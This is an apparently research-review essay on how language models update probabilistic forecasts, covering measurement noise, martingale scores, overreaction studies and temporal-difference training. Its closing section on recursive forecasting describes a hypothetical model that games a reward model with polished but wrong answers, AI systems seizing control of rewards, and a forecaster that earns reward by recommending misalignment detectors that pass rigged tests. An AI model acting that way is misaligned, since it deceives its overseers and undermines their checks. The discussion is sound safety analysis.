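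Other models gain less from averaging. In *CHAIN* (2026), the average of five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 has a Brier score of 0.2307 across eight datasets, compared with 0.2347 for one forecast. The difference implies noise of about 7 percentage points in a single forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) finds that averaging is much better than relying on one forecast, and warns that studies dramatically understate the uncertainty in a model's measured performance when they ignore the variation in its answers.

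*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collects three forecasts from a model for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance is between responses rather than between repeated answers. This seems to be much less noise, but noise can be a small share of the variance and still move a forecast by several points. If yes-or-no forecasts differed across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, noise that made up 4% of the total variance would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

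Errors of 7 to 10 points are about large enough to explain the human results. The volunteers who forecast geopolitical events had excess movement of 0.0137 per update, which equals 2s² when the error s is about 8 points. Augenblick and Rabin thought it implausible that noise explained all of the excess in people, but these language models seem to have roughly that much noise. With an error of 10.5 points, normalized excess movement on the earthquake question would be about 8 for yearly forecasts and 90 for monthly ones. The true figures may be lower, because these error estimates average over questions of all kinds and a forecast near 10% has little room to err downward.

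### The Martingale Score

Movement is not the only statistic that noise distorts. He and colleagues test language models with a regression. They take many pairs of earlier and later forecasts and fit the line

update = M × earlier forecast + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is zero on average for a rational forecaster. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If it is negative, forecasts tend to return towards the middle. The score detects only errors that depend on the earlier forecast. A model that raised every forecast by 5 points would have a score of zero, because this would change only the constant.

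He et al. used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine learning conference. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. In some runs a model reasoned step by step, and in others two copies of it debated. A separate copy of GPT-4o acted as a judge. It read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

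The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt with step-by-step reasoning. The three negative scores all came from paper decisions in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, although one would expect that prompt to produce positive scores. The average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. A score of 0.037 means a forecast of 80% rises by about 1.1 points more per step than a forecast of 50%. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Debate did better on forecasting questions, where none of its 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

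Noise can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes the slope down. Today's error e raises today's stated forecast and lowers the next update by the same amount. If the underlying forecasts have variance V across the sample, a rational forecaster's score will tend to

−s² / (V + s²).

If the underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, an error of 3 points gives a score of −0.022, and an error of 10.5 points gives −0.22. The bias is larger when the forecasts vary less from question to question. If the underlying forecasts on a set of long-range questions differ by only about 3 points and the error is 3 points, the score is −0.5, as if the forecaster reversed half of every deviation from the average.

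The judge is a more serious concern. It receives the whole chain of reasoning at once and fills in a probability for every step. Its prompt says to consider only the steps so far, but the conclusion may still influence the earlier probabilities. Suppose a rational model makes a single update with a root-mean-square size of 10 points, on questions whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the judge moves the earlier forecast a fifth of the way towards the later one, the model will get a Martingale Score of about 0.04, slightly above the average score on forecasting questions. He and colleagues checked their judge against three other models and two people, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the people followed the same procedure as the models, so their agreement doesn't rule out this influence.

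On forecasting questions, He et al. found that setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. This supports their reading of a positive score over a more harmless one, that a model might start with a cautious guess near 50% and become more confident as it works through the question. If that were the explanation, reasoning that pushed forecasts away from 50% should make them more accurate. However, the setups also differed in other ways.

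### Updating on experimental results

The models in that study received no new evidence while they reasoned. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets of real experiments, giving them new data at every step. In one, the model looks for the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, it chooses five combinations and then receives the results.

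A belief here is the probability that an option, such as a particular ligand, belongs to the best combination. To estimate these beliefs, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and assign the probabilities. As a second estimate, they calculated how often each option appeared in the combinations the model chose. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 over 13,484 rounds. This analysis covers six of the seven datasets, because GPT-5-mini could not assign clear beliefs in the seventh.

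Both estimates are noisy, so Akke and colleagues corrected both tests. They note that Augenblick and Rabin had derived the 2s² term without using it as a correction, and that He and colleagues do not mention the bias in the slope. (They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with finding the problem while it was searching for bugs, though its proposed fix was not sufficient.)

For the slope, the trouble is that today's error appears in both today's forecast and the next update. Akke and colleagues bring in the forecast from one round earlier, whose error appears in neither. The corrected score is

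covariance(next update, previous forecast) / covariance(current forecast, previous forecast).

The correction for movement uses the error that two consecutive updates share. If the current forecast is too high by chance, the update leading to it is too high and the next one is too low. A rational forecaster's true updates are uncorrelated, so the product of two consecutive stated updates averages −s². Multiplying that average by −2 gives 2s², the amount to subtract.

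To check the corrections, the researchers simulated an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and added as much noise as they had estimated in the models' beliefs. Without correction, the agent had a slope of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024 per step, so it appeared to overreact. With correction, neither value differed significantly from zero.

The language models still overreacted after the correction. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative in every round, for all the models and datasets. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the researchers kept the models from using knowledge of chemistry by replacing the chemicals' names with generic labels or disguising the task as a choice among unrelated words.

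The movement correction may understate the problem. If a model overreacts in one round and reverses itself in the next, the two updates have a negative product, so the correction removes them as noise. However, it removes too little noise if the judge's errors persist from one round to the next, or if the model's true updates tend to continue in the same direction.

It is less certain what the estimates measure. A sensible experimenter may test one ligand in the first round and a different one in the second to learn about both, so her choices would change a lot while her opinion of which ligand is best hardly changed. This is mainly a problem for the estimates based on choices, but the judge could also see the choices when it read the reasoning. It did not simply copy them, since in 35% of rounds an option it rated highest was not among those the model chose. The estimated beliefs were also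 clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the judge caused this.

### How one model could show both errors

The two studies have opposing results, and noise explains only part of the difference. Correcting for noise would raise the scores that He and colleagues report, but Akke and colleagues find overreaction even after correcting for it.

The studies differ most clearly in whether new data arrive. A model reasoning about a fixed question can become more attached to its first impression, while a model given a new result can move too far from its earlier view. Akke and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found entrenchment where models had prior knowledge but no data, and overreaction where they had weak data but no prior knowledge. They cite Bini, Cong and others (2026), who found that language models, like people, overreact to weak signals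 in card-drawing tasks. In the chemistry experiments, the models overreacted with and without prior knowledge, which suggests that the arrival of data matters more than prior knowledge does. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and judges, so comparing them is not a controlled test.

Entrenchment within an answer could cause excess movement between answers. Suppose a model forms a slightly different first impression of the earthquake question each month, depending on which articles it finds. With a Martingale Score of 0.04 per step, ten steps of reasoning would increase the differences between these first impressions by almost half. The stated forecasts would then move too much from month to month because each month's reasoning had reinforced that month's first impression too strongly.

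### Human forecasts as a standard

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) comes closer to ordinary forecasting. The researchers collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news headline, using only questions with at least 100 individual forecasts. They took new comments on a question as a sign that something had happened, and searched the preceding week's news for the article that best matched the comment. They then had a model forecast the event as of the date of the question, and again as of the date of the news with the headline added. They compared the change in its forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

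The researchers tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the base model behind each. When the models stated their probabilities, their updates matched the community's direction (up, down or no change) only 22% to 35% of the time. Random guessing would match a third of the time. The models did better when asked only for the direction of the change, with the largest model reaching 49%. The mean squared gap between a model's update and the community's was between 0.023 and 0.027, which is a root-mean-square gap of about 15 to 16 percentage points.

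Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too little to news. The squared gap alone can't establish this, because an update that is too large can produce the same gap as one that is too small. Better evidence is that the larger models too often answered "no change" when asked for a direction. Noise may also account for much of the gap. It would contribute about 0.022 if these models varied as much between answers as GPT-5.1 seems to. The answer format made this worse because the models had to give a whole number from 1 to 10, so their forecasts could change only in steps of about 10 points, nearly twice the size of a typical correct update over a year on the earthquake question.

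The 7-billion-parameter model did worse when it received every headline since the start of the question instead of only the latest. Its agreement with the community's direction fell from 35% to 32%, and its squared gap rose from 0.0232 to 0.0251. It also predicted a rise more often when the community had not moved. A rational forecaster should do better on average with more evidence, so these models evidently gave too much weight to headlines of little significance. The result may not apply to stronger systems. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks agents that record their probabilities as they research a question. On 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, one agent's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at its first recorded forecast to 0.160 at its last.

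The comparison also depends on whether the Metaculus community updates correctly. If its forecasts had 20% too much squared movement, like those of the geopolitical volunteers, its updates would be about 10% too large. A model that correctly moved by 10 points would then appear to move about 1 point too little, which is a small error next to a gap of 15 points. The community might instead update too little. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes a forecaster who is reluctant to change her mind and compromises between her previous forecast and the best current one, a habit the economist William Nordhaus discussed earlier. Yuan and colleagues defend their standard by citing Metaculus's good calibration, but calibrated forecasts can still move too much.

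The difference in information matters more than the community's biases. Metaculus forecasters could follow all the news between the two dates, whereas the model was given one headline. By the identity, a rational forecaster who receives only part of the news should expect its forecast to move less than that of one who receives all of it, so a perfectly rational model could look unresponsive in this test.

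The other problem is that Yuan and colleagues rescale the community's probability P before comparing it with the model's, using

h = σ(log₂(2P)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. A model that moved from 50% to 90% along with the community would thus appear to have moved 20 points too far. At the low end, the rescaling stretches updates slightly, so that a rise from 10% to 20% becomes one of 12 points. The rescaled values would not form a martingale even if the community's forecasts did.

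Yuan and colleagues chose a human standard because they think that scoring forecasts against outcomes penalizes a model for being reasonably uncertain. A single sensible 10% forecast does get a terrible score if the event happens, but over many questions the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Researchers can also use outcomes to estimate how far forecasts should have moved. If an agent's forecasts are well calibrated, the improvement in its Brier score equals its expected squared update. The improvement of 0.040 on ForecastBench would then correspond to a typical update of 20 percentage points between the first forecast and the last. Researchers could compare this with the agent's actual updates, after subtracting noise, without asking whether people would have moved as far.

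## What forecast updates can and cannot teach a model

If correct forecasts about 2056 hardly move in a year, it may seem that a model can hardly learn anything from how its forecasts move. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The expected squared size of a correct update equals the uncertainty that the forecaster expects it to resolve.
2. Little of the uncertainty about a distant event resolves in a month or a year.
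3. Until a question reaches an anchor, temporal consistency training learns only from updates.
4. Until then, it can therefore teach a model little about distant events.

The theorem that squared updates equal resolved uncertainty applies to a forecaster whose probabilities are correct. A model in training presumably makes mistakes, and the theorem doesn't limit the updates those mistakes cause. Little uncertainty resolves early in many thirty-year questions, but in the rail tunnel example, one parliamentary vote resolved about a third of it. The premise about training is true by definition, but some of the known outcomes that serve as anchors arrive long before 2056. For example, if a developer follows hundreds of faults, an earthquake will probably occur on one of them this year.

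Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of a correct update is not the amount there is to learn. Call today's forecast x and the later forecast y. If developers train the model to reduce the squared difference, the expected loss is

E[(x − y)²] = (x − E[y])² + Var(y),

where E[y] and Var(y) are the mean and variance of the later forecast given what is known today. Training changes x, so it can shrink (x − E[y])² but not Var(y). A model that already forecasts E[y] has nothing to learn on average, even if y swings widely.

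When the later forecasts y are correct, their mean E[y] is the correct forecast for today, and their variance Var(y) is the expected movement, which equals the uncertainty expected to resolve. The identity therefore determines how random the training targets are, but not how far today's forecast is from the correct one.

### Three parts of an observed update

An observed update can contain a response to news, predictable drift and reporting noise. Suppose a model gives the earthquake a 10% chance in October, but its November forecasts average 15% because it raises its forecast when it finds an alarming article and doesn't lower it when it finds none. Apart from this drift, suppose its forecast moves as much as a correct forecaster's would if the uncertainty resolved evenly. Each stated forecast also has a random error of 3 percentage points.

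| Part of the monthly update | Expected squared size | Average over many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Response to news | 0.00025 | 0 |
| Predictable drift | 0.0025 | +5 points |
| Reporting noise | 0.0018 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0046 | +5 points |

The identity limits only the response to news, which is about a twentieth of the total. Drift is ten times as large and easy to detect, because the other two parts average out across questions. Over 400 independent questions, the mean update would be 5 points with a standard error of about 0.2. A badly incoherent model can therefore receive a large corrective signal within a month, even on questions that won't resolve for thirty years.

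The signal shows that the October and November forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. If the October forecast of 10% was correct, the model should stop raising its forecast in November. Temporal consistency training would instead raise the October forecast to 15%. The later forecast rests on more evidence, but that is no reason to trust it if the model misreads the evidence. He and colleagues found that drift was linked to worse Brier scores, which suggests that removing drift may improve accuracy, but they did not train a model to drift less.

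The limit on the response to news also assumes that the model reacts by the right amount. The overreacting forecaster from the strain survey moves from 10% to either 50% or 1.2%. Her average update is a rise of 5.9 points, which counts as drift. The expected squared deviation from that average is 0.050, about five times the 0.0096 that correct updates would produce. Much of her error is predictable only after the survey reports. An observer who has seen a high-strain report can expect her 50% forecast to fall by 25 points on average before the question resolves.

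### Reducing the change on both sides

The most direct way to make forecasts consistent is to ask a model the same question on two dates and train it to reduce the squared difference between its answers. This rewards the model for ignoring news. A model that always answers 10% scores zero, the best possible score, but a rational model's expected score is above zero whenever news could change its forecast. The next table shows the strain survey, assuming the question resolves after the report.

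| Forecaster | Forecast after high or low strain | Expected squared update | Expected Brier score after the report | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds correctly | 25% or 3.6% | 0.0096 | 0.0804 | 0.0900 |
| Responds half as much | 17.5% or 6.8% | 0.0024 | 0.0828 | 0.0852 |
| Always says 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Always says 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.7300 | 0.7300 |

Before the outcome is known, the objective gives the same score to a forecaster who always says 10% and one who always says 90%. Adding the outcome as the last step of the chain penalizes the 90% forecaster, but the correct response still doesn't get the best score. The last column adds the squared change from the updated forecast to the outcome, which is the Brier score. The forecaster who responds half as much as she should scores best, because two medium-sized changes have a smaller sum of squares than a small one and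 a large one.

The problem gets worse as the chain of updates gets longer. Suppose a model makes thirty yearly updates, the last of which moves its forecast to the outcome. It minimizes the expected sum of its squared updates by spreading its response to each piece of news evenly over that year's update and all later ones. In the first year, it would therefore make a thirtieth of the correct update. If a geological measurement should raise its forecast from 10% to 15.5%, it would raise it to only 10.2%. If the uncertainty resolves evenly over the thirty years, its expected sum would be about 0.012, compared with 0.09 for a rational forecaster.

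Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, show the same failure in a simple simulation. The task is to forecast where a randomly moving quantity will be at time 1. It is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best forecast is always its current value. They let the program choose among forecasts of the form

[1 + θ(1 − t)] × current value.

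The correct θ is 0, but training to minimize squared changes produced −3/2. With that value, the forecast at time 1/3 is zero whatever the quantity's current value, and before then it has the wrong sign. Its expected movement is a quarter of the correct amount. Every forecast in this family is correct at time 1, so building in the correct final value did not prevent the error.

Jia and Zhou prove that, for quantities that move randomly and continuously, this objective amounts to minimizing how much the forecasts move. They quote Sutton and Barto, who write in their textbook that it achieves "something more like temporal smoothing than accurate prediction". The objective is suitable when nothing is random, because correct forecasts never change in that case.

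### Fitting today's forecast to a fixed later one

The method Sutton calls temporal-difference learning changes only the earlier forecast. Its simplest version uses the ordinary rule for learning from outcomes but replaces the outcome with the next forecast. Because training holds the later forecast fixed, the model can't improve its score by making that forecast less responsive to news.

However, a model that always forecasts 10% still scores perfectly on consistency between forecasts, so the last forecast must also be tied to the outcome. If the last forecast before resolution equals the average outcome, and every earlier forecast equals the average of the next one, then every forecast equals the average outcome. Similarly, Jia and Zhou prove that in their setting only one forecasting rule has both the martingale property and the correct final value. Sutton proves that a simple linear model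 trained this way converges on average to the correct predictions, provided each sequence ends in a known outcome and the training steps are small enough.

The updates on a resolved question, including the last one to 0 or 1, also add up to the error in the first forecast, which is the outcome minus that forecast. Sutton uses this to rewrite ordinary learning from outcomes as learning from successive updates, and for linear models both methods change the model identically. A developer who stops watching in 2036 has only the first ten years of updates, and so only part of that error.

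### Penalizing only predictable drift

A developer could avoid rewarding smoothness by penalizing only the part of an update that someone could have predicted. Augenblick and Rabin give the general condition that such a penalty would enforce. For a rational forecaster and any function f of her past forecasts,

E[ f(past forecasts) × (pₜ − pₜ₊₁) ] = 0.

Choosing f = 2pₜ − 1 gives excess movement, and choosing the previous update as f gives a test for autocorrelation. If a forecast never changes, pₜ − pₜ₊₁ is always zero, and so is its product with any f. No test of this form can therefore detect a model that always forecasts 10%, or one that always forecasts 90%.

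A model can also ignore a single source of evidence without being detected. If it ignores the strain survey but responds correctly to everything else, its forecasts still form a martingale, so a penalty on drift won't train it to use the survey. In the survey example, this omission makes its expected Brier score 0.0096 worse.

A penalty on drift is still useful for the model that goes from 10% to 15% every month, because it detects the error without outcome data. But the model could also reduce the penalty by responding less to new evidence, so developers would need another way to measure whether its forecasts are informative.

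### A model at the wrong level

A model can also respond sensibly to events and still give the wrong probability. Suppose the correct probability of an earthquake by 2056 is 10%, but the model's forecast is 30%, based on a constant chance of about 1.2% a year. After a quiet year, its forecast should fall to 29.2%, and after another to 28.3%. After an earthquake, it should rise to 100%. Next year's two possible forecasts, weighted by the model's own probabilities, average 30%.

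As long as a question stays open, the forecasts look exactly as they should for a fault with a 30% risk. The mistake shows up only in how often earthquakes happen. The forecasts imply that about 1.2% of such questions should resolve with an earthquake each year, but the true figure is 0.35%.

A developer would need about 750 independent question-years to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a one-sided test at the 5% level, according to the normal approximation. The expected number of earthquakes in that time is about nine under the model's forecast and between two and three under the correct one. The approximation is rough because these counts are small. If the developer rejects the 30% forecast when she sees three earthquakes or fewer, she will detect the wrong model about 73% of the time and wrongly reject a correct one about 2% of the time.

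The same calculation for final outcomes gives about 25 questions followed for thirty years, again about 750 question-years. Following more questions for a shorter time gives the developer evidence sooner, but doesn't reduce the amount needed. This approach also depends on the annual risk being constant. If most of the risk comes after 2045, the frequency of earthquakes in 2027 will be little evidence of whether 30% is too high.

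A developer who does know this year's frequency can use it to correct forecasts for 2056. Maystre and Russo (2022), in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, train models in this way to predict how long it will be until an event, such as a customer cancelling a subscription. Their targets combine what happened in the next step with the model's own predictions for the steps after it. For the earthquake question, the target is

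0.35% + 99.65% × (the model's forecast with one year less to go).

Suppose the developer applies this rule to forecasts with 1 to 30 years left, and sets the forecast to zero when no time is left. The 30% forecast falls to 29.4% after one round, 23.9% after ten, 17.2% after twenty and the correct 10% after thirty. Maystre and Russo prove that, if the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are known, repeating the calculation as many times as there are steps gives the correct answer from any starting guess. Each round is a calculation, so the developer doesn't have to wait thirty years to complete them.

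The training data needs to include the questions that resolved because an earthquake occurred during the year. A developer might leave them out because they have no later forecast to use as a target. Every remaining target would then be the model's forecast after a year without an earthquake, and repeated training would push both the wrong 30% forecast and a correct 10% forecast down to zero. The martingale property applies to the average over all the questions, including those that resolved.

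If a model is too simple to represent the correct forecasts, it may settle on wrong ones even with all the data. Maystre and Russo note that the forecasts most consistent with each other may then differ from those closest to the truth.

### Next year's forecast as a low-noise label

Small correct updates can make training easier. If the uncertainty on the earthquake question resolves evenly, next year's correct forecast has a variance of 0.003 around today's, while the final outcome has a variance of 0.09. Estimating the correct forecast for one type of question with a standard error of one percentage point therefore takes 900 outcomes but only 30 of next year's correct forecasts.

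Reporting noise reduces this advantage. If each later forecast has a random error of 10.5 points, as estimated for GPT-5.1, its variance rises to about 0.014, and the developer needs about 140 questions. Using next month's forecasts would reduce that number only to about 110, because noise accounts for nearly all of their variance. Averaging ten answers to each question next year would reduce it to about 40.

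Sutton uses a board game to explain why a later forecast can be a better label than the actual outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. She reaches a new position that leads to this bad one, but gets lucky and wins. A method that learns only from outcomes would rate the new position as good. Temporal-difference learning gives it the low value of the position that followed it. If the player already has the right value for the bad position, her lucky win adds no information about the new one.

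He also tested this with random walks along a row of positions, where the task was to predict which end the walk would reach. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. Temporal-difference methods made smaller errors on average than the conventional method, even though the conventional method fitted the outcomes in the training data as closely as possible. With only ten walks per set, fitting the outcomes closely also meant fitting a good deal of chance variation.

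The player in the board game relies on long experience of the bad position. Without such experience, low-noise labels bring no gain. Suppose a developer follows 900 similar faults until 2056 and fits each year's forecast to the next year's. If each of the thirty fits has a sampling variance of 0.003/900, the variances add up to 0.09/900, the same as if she had used the outcomes directly.

The gain comes from questions that start differently and later reach the same situation, as Cheikhi and Russo (2023) show in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. In their example, a company tests 100 versions of a web page. Some users of each version click through to the same checkout page, and a few of them buy something. Purchases are rare, so counting them separately for each version gives unreliable results. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies each version's click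 rate by the purchase rate among everyone who reached the checkout, which uses data from all 100 groups.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the squared error of temporal-difference learning divided by that of learning from outcomes equals the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For each situation that can follow a given starting point, some share of all visits to it come from that starting point. The coefficient is a weighted average of those shares, with more weight on situations that are common and whose next step resolves more of the remaining uncertainty.

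For yes-or-no forecasts, the identity makes these weights easy to calculate, because the variances of the steps add up to the starting uncertainty. Suppose 100 similar regions each have 100 resolved questions, and every question passes through a strain survey. The survey accounts for 0.0096 of the total uncertainty of 0.09, or about 11%. Only a region's own data show how often its faults have high strain. The other 89% comes from what happens after a given survey result, which data from all the regions help estimate, so the region's own share is 1/100. The coefficient is 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.01, or about 0.12. The standard error for one region falls from 3 points to about 1.

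In this example, temporal-difference learning helps more when the early updates are smaller, because more of the uncertainty then resolves after the regions' paths have merged. In Cheikhi and Russo's simulations of a process with 120 steps and 2,000 recorded paths, its squared error was about one-fifth that of learning from outcomes. The two methods give the same estimates when paths from different starting points don't meet until the end.

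The improvement can be even larger for comparisons between questions. In the same simulations, the squared error in the difference between two starting points was up to 100 times smaller. If both starting points lead to the same later situation, an error in the value of that situation affects both equally and cancels in the difference. For example, suppose one region has a 40% chance of a high-strain report and another has a 20% chance. If the later forecasts are correct, the regions' forecasts should be 12.1% and 7.9%. If the later forecasts are all 20 points too high, training will produce 32.1% and 27.9%. Both forecasts are then 20 points too high, but the difference between them is still correct at 4.2 points.

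### When the later forecast has forgotten something

These gains assume the Markov property, meaning that the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If users who saw a misleading web page are less likely to buy at checkout, a single purchase rate for everyone there will be wrong. A developer could record which page each user came from, but then no two groups would share a situation, and Cheikhi and Russo show that the benefit disappears. They leave open how to choose a description that is detailed enough to be accurate but general enough to share data.

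A language model's prompt may contain different articles for every question, so two questions almost never put the model in the same situation. Any benefit from sharing data across questions depends on how well the model recognizes that different articles have the same implications.

Forgetting can also turn good forecasts into bad ones. Suppose a model, like the forgetful forecaster described earlier, sees only the latest yearly strain survey. (As before, we ignore earthquakes during the survey years.) Its forecasts of 25% after high strain and 3.6% after low strain are well calibrated but don't form a martingale.

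Now suppose developers train the forecast after the final survey on outcomes, and each earlier forecast on the next one.

| Survey | Trained forecast after high strain | Trained forecast after low strain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 25% | 3.6% |
| One year earlier | 11.6% | 9.3% |
| Two years earlier | 10.2% | 9.9% |

Within two steps, the training has removed nearly all the information in the survey, even though the chain ends in a correct anchor. Training on outcomes would have taught the model to forecast 25% or 3.6% every year. Sutton recognizes the same danger in his board game. If the bad position always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new one, temporal-difference learning may do worse than learning from outcomes. To avoid this, developers would need to make sure the model making the later forecast still has the evidence behind the earlier one.

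### How errors travel along a chain

If next year's forecasts are 20 points too high, the model will learn the wrong probability from 30 labels, as quickly as it would have learned the correct one. The error can then pass to each earlier forecast in turn, back to the present.

If each forecast exactly matches the average of the next one, an error in a late forecast carries back to earlier forecasts, reduced only by the chance that the question resolves in between. Suppose the question is whether an earthquake will happen by a certain date, and the forecast goes to 100% if one does. If the forecast with one year to go is 20 points too high, and the question has about a 90% chance of still being open then, the forecast with thirty years to go will be about 18 points too high.

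Small errors in the same direction can also add up across links. If imperfect training adds half a point of upward error at every yearly link, the forecast thirty years ahead will be about 14 points too high. Monthly links give each label less variance, but there are 360 of them, and half a point of error at each would total more than 100 points. To benefit from the shorter wait, a developer would have to make the error per link much smaller.

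Correct information from an anchor travels back along the same links. In Sutton's simplest method, an outcome first changes only the forecast just before it, and each further pass through the data moves the correction back one more step. If the model sees each sequence only once, the outcome does little to correct most of the earlier forecasts. Sutton avoids this by spreading each update over several earlier forecasts, with less weight on older ones. In his random-walk experiment with a single pass through the data, an intermediate amount of spreading gave the best results.

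The model being trained usually produces the later forecasts too, so the targets change as it learns. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard (2024), in *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency*, produce the targets with a second copy of the model that slowly follows the first. In tests with two families of survival models, this worked better than targets that changed as fast as the model. They also mix these targets with observed outcomes in adjustable proportions. A slow copy can make training more stable, but if its forecasts start at 30% when 10% is correct, the targets will stay near 30% until outcomes correct them.

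### What the identity limits

When the later forecasts are correct, the identity limits the average variance of the labels, however wrong today's forecast is. A model that forecasts 30% when the correct forecast is 10% could therefore learn the correct value from such labels after one year. The labels would all be close to 10%, and their large difference from the model's forecast would be the signal.

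A model that produces its own labels has no such advantage. But if it follows Bayes' rule under its own probabilities, a related limit applies to its drift. By its own probabilities, it expects no change on average. Any average change must come from a difference between the probabilities it assigns to next year's news and the true ones. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

(average update)² ≤ (movement the model expects) × D.

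Here D measures how wrong the model is about next year's news. For each possible piece of news, we square the difference between the true probability and the model's probability, then divide by the model's probability. D is the sum of the results.

For the model at 30%, the possible news is an earthquake or a quiet year. Its expected movement is 0.0059 and D happens to be about the same, so its average update can't exceed about 0.6 points. The actual average, including the rare jumps to 100%, is a fall of 0.6 points, which reaches the limit. The model is wrong by 20 points, but in the first year the error shows up only as this average fall, which is hard to see because almost all updates are small and a rare few are huge.

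The original argument therefore holds for a model that is coherent but wrong, has no reliable later forecasts to learn from, and predicts little news. It doesn't apply to the model whose forecast rises by 5 points every month, because the argument assumes an expected change of zero. It also doesn't limit reporting noise, or how much a model can learn in a year from later forecasts already corrected using outcomes on older questions.

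## Training methods that use later forecasts as targets

A model may forecast the earthquake poorly because it can't accurately estimate the probability. It may also be able to work out a good forecast but give a different answer, because its training never rewarded accuracy on distant questions. Arun's recursive forecasting proposal, published in April 2026, is mainly meant for the second kind of model.

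### Recursive forecasting

Arun imagines a model in 2032 called Requiem. Its forecasts for the next two weeks are excellent, and its one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters. Its three-month forecasts come with polished reasoning but turn out wrong, even about intermediate events that it usually predicts well. This is because developers always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered, so they could check only forecasts of up to about a month against the truth. For longer forecasts, a reward model scored the answer immediately, and Requiem learned to write answers that would score well. Arun calls a model that pursues only near-term reward a myopic fitness-seeker.

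Recursive forecasting gives such a model a near-term reason to be accurate. For an election on November 7, it works as follows:

1. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will forecast on September 7 about its own October forecast.
2. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7. They reward the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On October 7, they ask who will win, and reward the September answer in the same way.
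4. After the election, they reward the October answer according to the result.

The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, the model does best by giving its true probability. In September, it expects to answer honestly in October, so it does best by predicting that answer. In August, it does best by predicting its September answer for the same reason. Under a squared-error reward, the martingale property makes each of these predictions equal to an honest direct forecast of the election. Arun would explain this to the model, since the incentive works only if the model understands it.

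Arun concedes that the method has several limits. If AI systems could seize control of the rewards before the question resolved, the forecaster would predict whatever it expected those systems to reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any such takeover. The outcome measure can also be flawed. If developers ask which technique will best detect misaligned models, and test the techniques on models they have deliberately misaligned, the forecaster can earn reward by recommending one that does well on the test but misses real misalignment.

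A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stick to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that they won't, each company speeds up in response, and the model earns its reward. The model must also believe that the developers will carry out the plan, or it will go back to writing answers that look good. The method would not help with a model that wants to please its users rather than earn reward.

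Commenters on the proposal raise two further objections. First, short-sightedness may be a useful safety property, because a short-sighted model does not make long-range plans. Linking its forecasts together builds a more far-sighted system, which is not obviously safer. Second, developers may not need later forecasts. They could ask the model about events that happened after its training text ended but before today, and score the answers immediately. This would work for Requiem's three-month forecasts, but not for a forecast about 2056.

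### Eliciting a forecast and teaching one

Sparse evidence hardly weakens the incentive to answer honestly if the model can already predict its average later forecast. Suppose it estimates that the honest forecast it makes next month for the earthquake will average 10%. Under a squared-error reward, answering 30% today instead of 10% lowers its expected reward by 0.2², or 0.04, however much news arrives during the month. Arun even hopes that the method will work before any training, once the model understands the reward.

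The length of the chain is a bigger problem. Only the last forecast is scored against the outcome, and every earlier one depends on what the model expects its later versions to forecast. Suppose the honest forecast is 10% throughout, but at each step the model assigns a 1% chance that the next version will ignore the scheme and answer 50%. With two later versions, as in the election example, its first answer would be 10.8%. With thirty yearly steps it would be about 20%, and with 360 monthly steps about 49%. A model that looks only a month ahead would need monthly steps.

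Arun discusses a similar problem with bias. Suppose a model is biased toward high forecasts and gains a small bonus for each extra point. Under the Brier score, the bonus shifts each forecast by a fixed amount relative to the next, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under a logarithmic score, the error grows exponentially, but over thirty steps it can still be smaller. With a bonus of 0.01 times the forecast, a 10% forecast becomes 25% under the Brier score but only about 13% under the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near zero more heavily.

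Arun expects training to correct such biases quickly, because each one produces a visible gap between one forecast and the next. On long-range questions the gap may be hard to detect. In this example it is half a point a year under the Brier score. If the model had as much reporting noise as GPT-5.1 seems to have, a developer would need about 4,000 independent pairs of yearly forecasts before the average gap reached two standard errors. Averaging ten answers at each date would reduce that to about 830 pairs.

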